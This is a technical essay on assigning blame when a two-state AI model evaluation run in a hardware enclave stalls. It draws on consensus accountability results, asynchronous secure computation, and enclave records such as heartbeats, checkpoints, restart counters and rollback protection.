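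A corrupted score is more dangerous for an innocent state. Suppose the correct score is 71%, but a faulty GPU produces 62%. With only one signed score, State B won't notice the error. If the states repeat the run on another machine with the same inputs and settings and get 71%, the two signed results will conflict. PeerReview would treat this mismatch as proof of misbehaviour, even though State A did nothing wrong.

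### When an innocent party contradicts itself

Something similar has happened in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates used to verify websites' identities. Each log's operator periodically signs a hash of all the entries so far. If the entries no longer match a signed hash, the operator may have altered the log to hide a false certificate.

On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program run by Andrew Ayer found such a mismatch in a log called Yeti 2022. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, attributes the mismatch to one entry out of more than 65 million. The log's operator reported that one bit had changed before the hash was signed. Ayer flipped each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn and found one flip that reproduced the operator's signed result. The likely cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

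The error supports this explanation because only one bit of the hash was wrong, whereas altering a certificate would normally change about half of the hash's 256 bits. The operator still could not repair the log, because it would have had to find a certificate that matched the damaged hash. The contradiction was permanent, and the log had to stop accepting new entries.

The two states could not rely on such a clear pattern. An error early in the model's arithmetic can spread through the later calculations and leave only a wrong but plausible score. A state that wanted to spoil a run could also flip a bit deliberately.

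Human mistakes can also produce contradictory signatures. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. In one, an operator reused a log's key for a test log. In another, an operator connected a test log to the data store of live logs. Both mistakes led to inconsistent signed statements. Ayer attributes none of the 23 failures to deliberate cheating by an operator, although the causes of four are unknown and probably technical.

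Formal guarantees against false blame don't protect parties that fail through such accidents. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) requires that a test never blame an innocent party, meaning one that the adversary does not control. Like the definitions of identifiable abort, its model has no separate category for a party with a faulty memory chip.

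A crash can lead to the same kind of false accusation. Suppose State A's machine fails in hour 15 and engineers restore it from a backup made in hour 14. If the machine continues its log from the backup, it will sign new contents under entry numbers it has already used. State B would then hold two signed hashes that can't belong to the same log, and PeerReview would expose State A even though it had only restored a backup. To avoid this, the machine would have to recover its latest log entries before signing anything else, or start a new log under a new run number that both states had approved.

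## How reliable must the network be before silence can be blamed on a party?

On a synchronous network, one missing message is enough to blame a party, but on the kind of network that PeerReview assumes, silence justifies suspicion at most. Real networks fall between these extremes, usually delivering messages on time but sometimes failing for minutes or hours.

Researchers often model such a network as partially synchronous. At first it may delay messages for any length of time, but from some moment on, every message arrives within a known limit. Nobody can predict when that moment will come or recognise it when it does.

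Suppose State B expects a progress message at noon and has received nothing by midnight. State A may have withheld the message, or the network may not have entered its reliable phase yet. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that State B therefore cannot guarantee identifying a guilty sender without risking accusing an innocent one. Whenever State B accuses the sender, the reliable phase may not have begun, so the sender may be innocent. If State B never accuses anyone, it never identifies a guilty sender. The proof applies even if only one party may be corrupted.

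Deadlines can still keep a protocol moving on such a network. Tendermint, a protocol used by the Cosmos Hub and other blockchains, lets a group of computers vote on each new block of transactions. According to *SoK*, every step has a timeout so that no computer waits forever for a message that is late or will never come. When the timeout expires, the group moves on to the next step or the next attempt. The protocol doesn't blame anyone for a timeout, so setting it too short only wastes time.

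### A limit on bad periods

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu, Roughgarden and Zanolini, 2025) examines what a group would have to assume about the network to name culprits when a consensus protocol stalls. In a consensus protocol, computers called nodes must agree on a single ordered list of transactions. The protocol has stalled if too many honest nodes have not confirmed a transaction by a fixed deadline. Without a deadline, nobody could say that the protocol had stalled, because it might recover later.

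Their model divides time into good periods, when every message arrives within the limit, and bad periods, when an attacker may delay messages at will. At most a fraction x of the periods in any sufficiently long window are bad. The network is synchronous if x = 0 and partially synchronous if x = 1.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden consider it plausible to assume, for the internet, a message limit of a few seconds, periods of tens of seconds, windows of tens of hours, and an x of tens of percentage points. For example, a 20-hour window contains 2,400 periods of 30 seconds. With x = 0.2, up to 480 of them, or four hours in total, may be bad.

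Their main result is that a stalled group can identify culprits exactly when x < 1/2 and fewer than half of the nodes are corrupted. If fewer than a third are corrupted, standard protocols do not stall in this sense, so no culprits need to be identified.

### Who accuses whom

The method builds on a modified Tendermint. In each attempt, a randomly chosen leader proposes a block, and the nodes vote on it in two rounds, each of which needs votes from more than two thirds of the nodes. Every node also passes on whatever it receives, so in a good period, once one node has seen a proposal, all the others will have it within one message limit. That node can then work out when their votes should arrive. The modified protocol waits longer between steps to make these inferences safe. A node accuses every other node whose vote has not arrived by the time it should have.

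In a good period, honest nodes never accuse each other, because their votes arrive on time. If an attempt with an honest leader fails in a good period, at least a third of the nodes must have failed to vote, and all honest nodes accuse them.

A corrupted leader could ruin an attempt alone, for example by proposing nothing, so the method makes each period long enough for several attempts. If fewer than half of the nodes are corrupted, the chance that ten randomly chosen leaders are all corrupted is less than 1 in 1,000.

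The simplest rule names any node that a majority of nodes accuse in a majority of periods. This rule never names an honest node. In a good period, only the corrupted minority can accuse an honest node. A majority can therefore accuse an honest node only in bad periods, and fewer than half the periods are bad.

### How culprits could escape, and how the rule catches them

The simple rule never names an innocent node, but it may fail to name a guilty one. Suppose 49 of 99 nodes are corrupted, and 60 of 100 periods are good. To keep the group stalled, 33 corrupted nodes have to stay silent in each good period, and they can take turns. A majority then accuses 33 nodes in each of the 60 good periods, which makes 1,980 accusations, or about 40 per corrupted node. In the 40 bad periods, the corrupted nodes behave perfectly while network delays make honest nodes look silent. No corrupted node is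 accused in the required 51 periods, so the rule names nobody.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden solve this by discarding bad periods that don't resemble the good ones. Any two good periods must have many suspects in common, because both sets of at least 33 come from the same 49 corrupted nodes. At least 33 + 33 − 49 = 17 nodes must be in both sets. The improved rule works in three steps:

1. For each period, list the nodes that a majority accused.
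2. Keep a period only if its list contains at least a third of all nodes and shares at least a sixth of all nodes, here 17, with the lists of at least half of the periods.
3. Name every node that is on the lists of more than half of the periods kept.

All 60 good periods pass, because each matches the other 59. To pass, a bad period has to match at least 50 others. Only 39 of those can be bad, so it must match at least one good period. The 17 or more suspects that the two periods share are all corrupted.

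Taking turns no longer works, because at least one corrupted node must be listed in more than half of the periods that count. If the lists from the bad periods contain only honest nodes, the rule discards those periods, and each corrupted node is listed in about 40 of the remaining 60 on average. If all the bad periods pass instead, each adds at least 17 accusations against corrupted nodes. The total rises to at least 1,980 + 40 × 17 = 2,660, an average of about 54 periods out of 100 for each corrupted node.

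Honest nodes are still safe because they never appear on the lists from good periods, and good periods remain a majority because the rule keeps all of them.

### How many culprits the rule names

The full version names more culprits if the network is better than the bare minimum. Let n be the number of nodes and τ the largest number of corrupted nodes that the designers allow for. After a stall, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden guarantee that the rule names at least

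τ − ⌊(1 + x)(τ − n/3) / (1 − x)⌋

corrupted nodes, where the brackets mean rounding down. There is also a small chance of failure because the leaders are random. For n = 99, τ = 41 and x = 0.2, the difference τ − n/3 is 41 − 33 = 8. The fraction is 1.2 × 8 / 0.8 = 12, so the rule names at least 41 − 12 = 29 nodes.

The 12 comes from counting accusations. With x = 0.2, an honest node can be on the lists of at most 20% of the periods kept, so the rule can name any node listed in more than 20%. If the rule keeps 100 periods, at least 80 are good, and each good period has at least 33 corrupted nodes on its list. Any two good periods share at least 33 + 33 − 41 = 25 suspects. The rule now requires this larger overlap, so each bad period it keeps has at least 25 corrupted nodes on its list. The lists therefore contain corrupted nodes at least 80 × 33 + 20 × 25 = 3,140 times.

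Suppose all 41 are corrupted and u of them escape. Each of the u that escape can be on at most 20 lists, and each of the others on at most 100. So 20u + 100(41 − u) must be at least 3,140, which means u is at most 12.

The next table gives the guaranteed number for 99 nodes and two values of τ.

| Share of bad periods | Culprits named if up to 41 nodes may be corrupted | Culprits named if up to 49 nodes may be corrupted |
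|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 |
| 10% | 32 | 30 |
| 20% | 29 | 25 |
| One third | 25 | 17 |
| 40% | 23 | 12 |

No method could guarantee more than 33, because 33 silent nodes are enough to stall the protocol and the other corrupted nodes can follow the rules. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that when a third of the periods are bad, their rule is the best possible for Tendermint and similar protocols, and they conjecture the same for all protocols.

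The rule is slow because a transaction must remain unconfirmed for a whole window before it counts as stalled, and the nodes may then need two more windows to exchange their records and accusations. With 20-hour windows, those responsible might not be identified until 60 hours after submission.

The resulting evidence, which Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden call a certificate of guilt, consists of accusations that a majority of the nodes have signed. It is weaker than two contradictory signatures from the same node, which prove a fault however unreliable the network is. A certificate of guilt is reliable only if the network had no more bad periods than the designers assumed, and no one can check that from the certificate alone.

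### Why the limit is one half

Both limits follow from pairs of stories that produce the same evidence but have different culprits.

Suppose 50 of 100 nodes crash. The other 50 can't safely continue alone, because the network may only have cut them off from the first 50, who might be confirming a different list. So the protocol stalls, and the 50 working nodes have to produce a certificate against at least one silent node. Now suppose instead that the silent nodes are honest and the other 50 are corrupted. The corrupted nodes ignore everything the honest ones send and otherwise act exactly as the working nodes did in the first case, so they produce the same certificate, which now names an honest node. This can happen even on a perfect network, so no method of assigning blame works if half of the nodes may be corrupted. The result covers every protocol that keeps honest nodes' lists consistent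 on a partially synchronous network, even if it guarantees this only when no node is corrupted.

The limit on bad periods needs three groups. Let groups 1 and 2 have 34 nodes each and group 3 have 32. In the first half of a window, group 2 appears to be cut off. In the second half, group 1 does. At any time, only 66 nodes can vote together, one fewer than the protocol needs. Two stories explain this:

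- Group 2 is corrupted and only pretended to be cut off. The network really did cut off group 1 later.
- The network really did cut off group 2. Group 1 is corrupted and later pretended to be cut off.

In each story, 34 nodes are corrupted and the network is bad exactly half the time. The nodes in group 3 receive the same messages at the same times, so they can't tell the stories apart, and a certificate against either group would be false in one of the stories. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove this limit for protocols that tolerate the largest possible number of corrupted nodes. Such protocols therefore can't identify culprits on an ordinary partially synchronous network, where x = 1.

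### Blame on real connections

Cheng and colleagues study a subtler attack, in which a node is silent only towards some of the others. Suppose up to f nodes may be corrupted. If a node withholds its messages from f honest nodes, the rest of the group can't tell whether it is guilty or the f complaints are all lies. On a perfect network, f + 1 complaints prove the silence, because they can't all be lies.

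On a real network, honest nodes also complain about each other because messages get lost. In tests with 2% of messages lost, a rule that required only f + 1 accusers falsely accused 91.2% of the honest nodes, compared with 0.002% for a rule that required a majority.

The share of bad periods also has to be estimated. Cheng and colleagues ran 46 nodes in Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo, 15 of them corrupted, and lost 3.9% of messages on average. Their system classed five of 50 voting rounds (10%) as bad. It then convicted any node that had drawn enough accusations in more than a set share of the remaining rounds. It convicted ten honest nodes when that share was set to zero, and none when it was set to 16% or more. But higher settings also let corrupted nodes escape, and at 49% all 15 did.

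Corrupting more nodes can also have the same effect as a worse network. In another test, Cheng and colleagues set the share at 20% and corrupted 20 nodes, the most the design allowed. The system convicted either one or seven honest nodes, depending on how the corrupted nodes chose their turns. So little margin was left that ordinary message loss put honest nodes above the limit.

Cheng and colleagues also distinguish between accusing a node and convincing an outsider. As long as some periods are good (x < 1), honest nodes can correctly accuse silent ones in those periods. But an outsider who sees accusations from a single period doesn't know whether it was a good one, so certificates that convince third parties require x < 1/2. When more than half of the periods may be bad, they suggest using the accusations only for purposes such as watchlists or choosing which nodes to connect to.

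### Secure computation when messages may be late

Setting too short a deadline in a secure computation can do more damage than falsely accusing an honest party. Blum, Liu-Zhang and Loss warn in *Always Have a Backup Plan* that protocols designed for synchronous networks can become completely insecure when messages are late. In the 1987 protocol, for example, the other parties reconstruct a silent party's secret input, so they would expose the input of an honest party that was merely slow.

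Blum and colleagues construct a protocol that still delivers a result if the network turns out to be asynchronous. It tolerates t_s corrupted parties on a synchronous network and t_a on an asynchronous one. Such a protocol exists only if t_a + 2t_s < n, where n is the number of parties. With ten parties, for example, t_s could be 4 and t_a 1. With two parties, the protocol cannot tolerate any corruption.

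Protocols designed for asynchronous networks don't rely on deadlines. If t of n parties may be corrupted, the others can wait for inputs from at most n − t parties, because the rest may never answer. Some of those left out may be honest but slow, and the computation then goes ahead without their inputs, which researchers call input loss. A large survey can tolerate losing a few answers, but the two states' evaluation needs both inputs.

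Damgård, Patil and colleagues (2025) show that allowing a perfectly secure protocol to abort does not change how many corrupted parties it can tolerate. A synchronous protocol still needs 3t < n and an asynchronous one 4t < n. Tolerating one corrupted party therefore takes at least four parties on a synchronous network and five on an asynchronous one.

Appan, Heath and Ren (2026), in *Asynchronous MPC with Abort*, find a similar obstacle that is not limited to perfect security. Under the standard definitions, allowing an abort neither lets an asynchronous protocol tolerate more corrupted parties nor reduces input loss. They therefore relax the definition of correctness, so that a protocol must produce the correct result only when all parties are honest and at most A of them are slow.

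Under this definition, selective abort, in which some honest parties may get the result while others do not, is possible with t corrupted parties if and only if

A < (n − t)/2.

With four parties and one corrupted, A must be below 1.5, so the protocol can tolerate one slow party. With two parties and one corrupted, A must be below one half, so neither party may be slow. Unanimous abort, in which either all honest parties get the result or none do, is harder to achieve. It requires t < n/3 even if no party is slow, so two parties cannot achieve it if one may be corrupted.

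Identifiable abort doesn't carry over directly to asynchronous networks. If a protocol always had to name someone when a party's silence made a run fail, it would sometimes name an honest party with a slow connection. Appan and colleagues introduce a separate notion, asynchronous identifiable abort, and show that a protocol can combine it with fairness, which means corrupted parties can't learn the result while keeping it from the honest ones.

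Their protocol also limits input loss to the smaller of A and t. If three parties may be corrupted but only one may be slow, the computation leaves out at most one honest party's input instead of three. If no party is slow, it leaves out none.

### Evidence of cheating, but not of stalling

Civit and Guerraoui (2026), in *Accountable Asynchronous Multi-Party Computation*, take another approach, which produces evidence without any assumption about delays. Their protocol normally tolerates t corrupted parties, where t < n/3, and then guarantees everyone a correct result. If more than t but fewer than n − t parties are corrupted, one of two things happens:

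- The protocol still protects secrets and never gives an honest party a wrong result, but it may not deliver any result.
- Every honest party obtains evidence against at least n − 2t corrupted parties, which anyone can check.

With ten parties and t = 3, the protocol must be able to proceed after hearing from only seven. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so if two groups reach conflicting conclusions, the shared members must have told them different things. With four to six corrupted parties, the protocol therefore either stays safe or exposes at least four of them.

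If the corrupted parties simply stop, the run falls under the first outcome, in which secrets stay safe, no result arrives, and nobody has to receive evidence. Civit and Guerraoui thus guarantee evidence only when privacy or correctness fails.

With two parties, the condition t < n/3 means t = 0, so the protocol always waits for both. A single corrupted party can then only stall the run. It cannot produce the second outcome, because that would require evidence against two corrupted parties.

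### What two states can use

A limit on bad periods can help State B reach its own conclusion. Suppose the states have good reason to believe that the link between them is down for at most 10% of any ten-hour window. This means the link can never be down for more than an hour at a stretch. Suppose also that the enclave's messages stop in hour 15 and nothing arrives for two hours, although State A should have kept resending them. A partition can't explain all of that silence. If State B's own equipment was working, the fault must lie at least partly on State A's side.

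This rules out only a partition as the full explanation. Even a correct certificate wouldn't distinguish between the other three causes, because the proof in *Accountable Liveness* that uses 50 silent nodes treats crashed nodes as corrupted.

The limit is also harder to justify between states than between companies. In the model, the attacker chooses which periods are bad but can never exceed the share x. A state that controls the cables or the companies that run them could exceed it, and the other state might be blamed for an outage it didn't cause. Service records from peaceful months would be little help in predicting what a government might do during a dispute.

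Public certificates do not carry over to two nodes. The theorem requires that fewer than half the nodes be corrupted, which with two nodes means none. The rule also fails, because a majority of two is both nodes, so State A would have to sign an accusation against itself.

The tasks also differ. Consensus nodes are interchangeable and vote repeatedly, so a rule can compare their behaviour over thousands of periods. The evaluation has the model on only one machine and produces one score, and only its progress messages resemble a long series of votes.

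Adding witnesses would bring the states closer to the theorem's setting. Suppose the two states and three witnesses each run a node and keep a shared log of the progress messages. Adding an entry to the log takes four of the five votes. If only State A's node goes silent, the other four can keep adding entries and record its missing votes. If two nodes go silent, no more entries can be added. With x = 0.2 and at most two corrupted nodes, the formula guarantees that the rule identifies both silent nodes.

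But it would identify the nodes that failed to vote on the log, and State A's node could run on a different machine from the enclave. State A could then keep voting on time while its staff switched the enclave off.

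## What can an enclave show about why it stopped?

Evidence that the enclave is running has to come from the enclave itself, because a shared log of votes can't show it. State A, the enclave's host, supplies the power, cooling and network connection, and its software controls when the enclave gets processor time. State A can therefore stop the enclave at any moment, and a stopped enclave can't sign a statement about what happened.

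Designers give hosts this power on purpose. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) notes that availability is not the main design goal of enclaves. It formalises the property that the host always regains control of the machine, whatever the enclave's software does. A cloud company needs this to recover a machine from a customer whose program has hung. Another property protects the customer by requiring that software that is ready to run eventually gets its turn, but it sets no limit on the delay.

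The same holds for GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the protections of Nvidia's H100, which keep data secret and detect tampering but don't guarantee service. Whoever controls the host can cut the enclave off at will, detach a GPU from it, or pull the GPU out of the machine.

Some research designs limit the host's control over the processor. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) describes work on one such design, Sancus, which can guarantee that an enclave runs at regular intervals and reacts in time if an expected message doesn't arrive. Sancus can't guarantee that messages cross a network the host controls, and it still needs electricity.

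The signed attestation report shows which code the enclave loaded. State B can use it to work out what the enclave will do if it keeps running, but not whether it will finish. To find that out, State B depends on what the enclave signs before it stops and what a restarted enclave can sign afterwards.

### Receipts and heartbeats

A receipt is a signed statement that the enclave has completed a step. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave signs one receipt for the whole audit, which ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When people later use the audited model, an enclave also signs a receipt for each answer.

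The two states could ask for a receipt containing a hash of the answers and a hash of the previous receipt after every ten questions. If State B holds the receipt for question 8,690, it knows the model got at least that far. State A can't forge a receipt, but it can withhold one, so a missing receipt doesn't show that the step failed.

A heartbeat is a signed message that the enclave sends at regular intervals, like the progress messages in the example. It should include the latest receipt, because otherwise a small program could keep sending heartbeats after the evaluation froze.

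State A can also delay heartbeats. Suppose it holds back each one for ten minutes from the start of the run. State B still receives one a minute. If State A cuts the power after 17 hours and 13 minutes, heartbeats keep arriving for another ten minutes, which gives State A time to prepare an excuse before State B notices anything.

State B can prevent this by sending the enclave a new random number every minute and requiring the next heartbeat to contain it. If a heartbeat arrives at 17:23 with the number that State B sent at 17:22, the enclave must have signed that heartbeat within that minute.

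Heartbeats can also help after a silence. The enclave's own key pair is new at each start. If the designers keep the private key out of all backups, it disappears when the enclave stops. The first message after an hour of silence can then show what happened in the meantime:

- If the old key signed it and the enclave has completed another hour of work, the enclave kept running and only the connection failed.
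- If the old key signed it but the work has not advanced, the enclave was paused or stuck.
- If a new key signed it, the old enclave has probably stopped, and State B needs a new attestation report.

None of these messages shows who unplugged the cable or paused the machine.

### Why an enclave needs an outside clock

An enclave could timestamp its records, but the host can often influence its clock. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem for SGX, a type of Intel enclave that protects a single program. The program reads the time from a counter in the processor, but the host's operating system can interrupt the program, change the counter, and let it continue. If State A paused such an enclave at 17:23 for forty minutes and then set the counter back, the next record would still be stamped 17:23. The program can detect that it was interrupted, but not for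 how long.

Enclaves that protect a whole virtual machine are safer in this respect. With Intel's TDX, which the 2026 pilot used, tampering with the counter causes an error when the enclave resumes. But even if nobody has tampered with the counter, a newly started enclave can't use it to measure how long the machine was off.

The enclave therefore needs the time from outside, and the host controls the connection. In the usual method, the enclave sends a request at time T₁ on its own clock. A time server receives it at T₂ and replies at T₃ on the server's clock, and the reply reaches the enclave at T₄. The enclave then estimates how far its clock is behind:

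θ = (T₂ − T₁ + T₃ − T₄) / 2.

Suppose the clocks agree and each message takes two seconds. The four times could be 0, 2, 2 and 4, which gives θ = 0. If the host delays the reply by six seconds, T₄ becomes 10 and θ becomes −3. The enclave would then set its clock back three seconds, although the clock was right.

Bettinger and colleagues reduce this risk by having enclaves on several machines check each other's clocks. Their protocol works with 2f + 1 machines if at most f have malicious hosts. An enclave may give out the time only if its clock agrees with the time server and with f other enclaves. With a check every 64 seconds, the clock may differ from the server's by at most 960 microseconds.

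An enclave that fails these checks stops giving out the time. This is a good defence against the attacker Bettinger and colleagues have in mind, a host that wants to keep the service running with a false clock. It does little against State A, which may want the service to stop.

State B can avoid much of the problem by sending random numbers and timing the replies on its own clock. If an outsider doesn't trust that clock, a witness could send the numbers instead.

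Comparing the current time with the time an enclave has spent running can reveal pauses. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes enclaves for small devices that can read both. If an hour passes between two records but the enclave has run for only twenty minutes, it spent the other forty waiting.

### Checkpoints and restart counters

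A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work so far. For the evaluation it could be small, containing only the answers, the scores and the state of the random-number generator. The participating states can load the weights and questions again, and the enclave can check their hashes to make sure nobody has changed them.

In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the keys for data on the disk exist only in the enclave's protected memory, so after a power cut nobody could read a checkpoint that the enclave had encrypted with them.

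One solution is to seal the checkpoint, which means encrypting it with a key that the chip gives only to the same software on the same chip. But if the chip burns out, the key is lost. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes another solution, in which an outside service releases a key only to an enclave with a valid attestation report. The two states could each hold half of the key, so that neither could read the checkpoint alone and both would have to approve a restart.

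State A could still delete the checkpoint and blame a broken disk. To prevent this, the enclave can send an encrypted copy to State B and put the checkpoint's hash in the next heartbeat.

A restart counter would record how often a machine has started. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI chips contain counters that can only go up and that keep their value without power. If such a counter went from 6 to 9 but State B had seen only one new attestation report, the other two starts would need an explanation. State A could raise the count by restarting the machine, but couldn't lower it.

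O'Gara and colleagues also consider what happens if the power fails before the chip has saved the latest value. The permanent memory is slow and wears out with frequent writing, so they suggest saving a fast-changing value about once an hour. A capacitor, which stores a little electricity, would let the chip save the final value when the power failed. A similar part could perhaps let the chip record that the voltage had dropped. That record would distinguish a power failure from a frozen program, but it wouldn't show who caused the power failure.

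### Error reports

A failing machine may report errors before it stops, but how far these reports can be trusted depends on who can write them. Gu and colleagues assume that the host may control the server's firmware, operating system and management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the server. Servers usually keep their records of processor and memory errors in these places, so State A could delete or invent entries.

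GPU fault reports are better protected. Gu and colleagues deliberately caused memory faults, which occur when a program tries to use memory incorrectly. The GPU encrypted a report of each fault and placed it in memory the host could access. Software in the enclave then collected, checked and decrypted it. The host could not read or forge the reports, but it could see a pointer change whenever the GPU logged a new one. State A could use this signal to cut the power before the enclave passed the report to State B.

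Even a genuine report doesn't show what caused the error. If State A detaches a GPU, the enclave detects that the GPU no longer responds, as it would after a hardware failure. If State A turns off the cooling, the machine may accurately report overheating.

When a protected virtual machine uses several H100 GPUs, a host with access to the links between them could also corrupt the data and cause what looks like a hardware fault. Gu and colleagues' test machine had eight H100s, but its software allowed a protected virtual machine to use only one. Later software allows several, but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted for speed.

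Some reports don't identify a problem. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) lists 112 errors on the H100s in the Delta computing system, 70 of which had a code that Nvidia's manual does not describe in detail.

Secrecy also makes failures harder to diagnose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that enclaves switch off debugging tools and performance counters because these could leak what the enclave is computing. Engineers normally use these tools to find out why a program failed.

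The last entries in a log are often the most useful, but also the most likely to be missing, because they wait in temporary memory before reaching the disk. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) studies attackers who delete entries and then crash the machine so that the gap looks like normal damage. If the temporary memory holds c entries and the surviving log ends at entry n, the paper treats entries n − c + 1 to n + c as unreliable. With c = 5 and n = 1,043, these are entries 1,039 to 1,048.

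Avizheh and colleagues protect older entries with changing keys. The machine uses a new key for each entry and deletes the old one, so an attacker who breaks in later can't rewrite earlier entries. A second key changes at random moments, which makes it hard to rewind the log unnoticed. For the two states, sending new entries to State B with each heartbeat is simpler, since State A can't delete anything State B already has.

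| Record | What it shows | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The enclave completed a certain step | Withhold it |
| Heartbeat with State B's random number | The enclave was running within a known minute | Withhold it |
| Checkpoint | How far the work had got | Delete its own copy or load an older one |
| Restart counter | How often the machine has started | Raise it with extra restarts |
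| GPU error report | What the GPU reported to the enclave | Block the report or cause a real error |
| The host's error log | What State A chooses to present | Delete, change or invent entries |

### A stop in hour 17

Suppose the enclave sends a heartbeat every minute, saves a checkpoint every hour, and passes on any error reports it receives. At 17:22, State B sends the enclave a new random number. At 17:23, State B receives heartbeat 1,043, the last message to arrive. It contains the random number, a receipt for 8,690 questions, and the hash of the 17:00 checkpoint, but no error reports.

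The heartbeat proves that the enclave was still running after 17:22, so State B can reject a claim by State A that the whole machine burned out at 16:50. But the heartbeat doesn't show that the enclave had stopped by any particular time, because the enclave may still be running behind a broken cable.

The checkpoint covers the first 8,500 questions, so a restart would repeat only 190 questions, or about 23 minutes of work. State B has a copy of the checkpoint, so State A can't refuse to continue on the grounds that 17 hours of work are lost.

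The lack of error reports makes a gradual failure, such as a GPU producing errors for hours, less likely. It is consistent with a sudden crash, a power failure or a broken link. If the last heartbeat had included a report that one GPU had stopped responding, State B would know that trouble had begun inside the machine before the heartbeats stopped. A broken link alone couldn't explain such a report, although State A might have detached the GPU.

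The enclave's records can't be used to distinguish between two explanations for the silence. In one, an official in State A orders the power cut at 17:23:30, and in the other, a transformer outside the building fails at the same second. The two runs are identical until then, so the enclave has signed the same records in both, and it can't sign anything afterwards.

More frequent heartbeats would narrow the time of the stop from a minute to perhaps a second, but both explanations would still fit. A final note saved using power from a capacitor wouldn't distinguish them either, because the voltage drops in both cases. State B would have to look for evidence outside the machine, such as whether neighbouring buildings also lost power.

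### Restarting as a test

State B can also ask State A to restart the run. This applies Aumann and Lindell's argument about saving records to disk, with a checkpoint in place of the record:

1. State A starts a new enclave with the same code, and State B checks its attestation report.
2. State A loads the weights and State B loads the questions. The enclave checks both against the hashes in the checkpoint.
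3. State B compares the checkpoint's hash with the one in heartbeat 1,043. Both states then release their halves of the key to the new enclave.
4. The enclave continues from question 8,501.

As with a saved record, State A owes an explanation if it has had time to restart but hasn't. Replacing a burned-out GPU or finding another machine may take longer than waiting for power to return.

A software bug allows a more specific test. If question 8,691 crashed the program, the program should crash again when the enclave reaches that question with the same random choices. State A might fake a second crash by cutting the power at about the same point. If the program also crashes at question 8,691 on a machine that State A doesn't control, that is much stronger evidence for State A's explanation.

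The 190 repeated questions provide a further check. If the software reproduces its calculations exactly, the hashes of the new answers should match the old receipts. A mismatch could reveal a hardware fault that changed an answer without stopping the run. But GPU calculations can vary slightly from run to run, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of a fault unless the designers prevented this variation.

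A successful restart limits the harm to a delay, as long as State A can't alter the checkpoint, but it doesn't prove that the claimed crash was an accident. State B also gains some power, since it can prevent the restart by withholding its half of the key. If it does so after State A has provided a valid enclave, State B becomes the one suspected of withdrawing.

### Why nobody should be able to replay old checkpoints

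A restart is a fair test only if the enclave resumes from the latest checkpoint. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a host crashes an enclave, puts older data back on the disk, and restarts it. The old data still has valid encryption and hashes, so without further protection the restarted program "cannot distinguish an offline rollback attack from a benign crash".

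For example, a program might block an account after ten wrong passwords and store the number of attempts on the disk. An attacker who repeatedly restores the disk to an earlier state gets unlimited guesses.

In the evaluation, State A could use the same trick to give its model another try. Suppose both states are due to receive the score. State A reads its copy, blocks State B's, claims that the machine crashed in hour 17, and restarts from the 17:00 checkpoint. Unless the software repeats its random choices exactly, the model may do better on the remaining questions the second time.

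A counter that can only go up can prevent the host from restoring an enclave from an old checkpoint. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explains how an enclave raises the counter each time it saves its state and stores the new value with the data as a version number. If the counter is at 23 and the host supplies a checkpoint with version number 17, the enclave rejects it.

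The order of these two steps matters. If the enclave raises the counter to 18 and loses power before saving checkpoint 18, an honest host has only checkpoint 17, which the enclave will reject as old. If the enclave saves first and accepts checkpoints that differ from the counter by one, an honest host can recover from such a crash, but a dishonest host may be able to roll the enclave back one step.

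Moving to another machine causes a further problem, because the new machine's counter starts at zero. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* solves this by transferring the old value and adding it to the new counter. But the value can't be transferred from a machine that has burned out, so the states would need a copy of it elsewhere.

Chu and colleagues distinguish between detecting a replay and resisting it. An enclave that only detects old data will refuse to use it, but may then be unable to continue, so the host can use a replay to stop it. State A could delete the latest checkpoint, offer an old one, and blame the resulting failure on a damaged disk.

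To resist a replay, an enclave must be able to recover the latest data from elsewhere. Rollbaccine sends backup machines a copy of everything an enclave writes to disk. The program waits for the backup only when it has marked data that must survive a crash, and Rollbaccine copies the rest in the background. The copying slowed programs by at most 19% in all but one test. The two states would need to copy only one small checkpoint an hour, and State B's encrypted copy could serve as the backup.

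State A could misuse even the latest checkpoint by starting two enclaves from it and letting State B see only the more favourable one. Both would have the right version number. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 proposed uses of SGX and found that about 20% were vulnerable to such cloning, including some that used counters. State B can guard against cloning by releasing its half of the key only once per restart, encrypted for one particular enclave.

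### Two enclaves under different hosts

Even with all of these records, a single host can still stop the run. The states could remove that power by running the evaluation in two enclaves at once, one in State A and the other under a different host. If State A's machine stopped in hour 17, the other could still deliver the score.

Comparing the two runs would also help to explain a failure:

- If both enclaves stop at the same question, a bug in their shared software is the likely cause.
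- If only one stops, the cause probably lies with its machine, its host or its connection.
- If both stop at the same time but at different questions, the states should look for something the machines share, such as a power supply, a network or a key service.
- If both finish with different scores, one may have a hardware fault, although different types of chip can also produce slightly different results.

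State A could still withdraw by refusing to load its weights into the second enclave. But once both enclaves had everything they needed, State A could no longer prevent State B from receiving the score by switching off its own machine. It would have less reason to switch the machine off, and an accidental stop would matter less.

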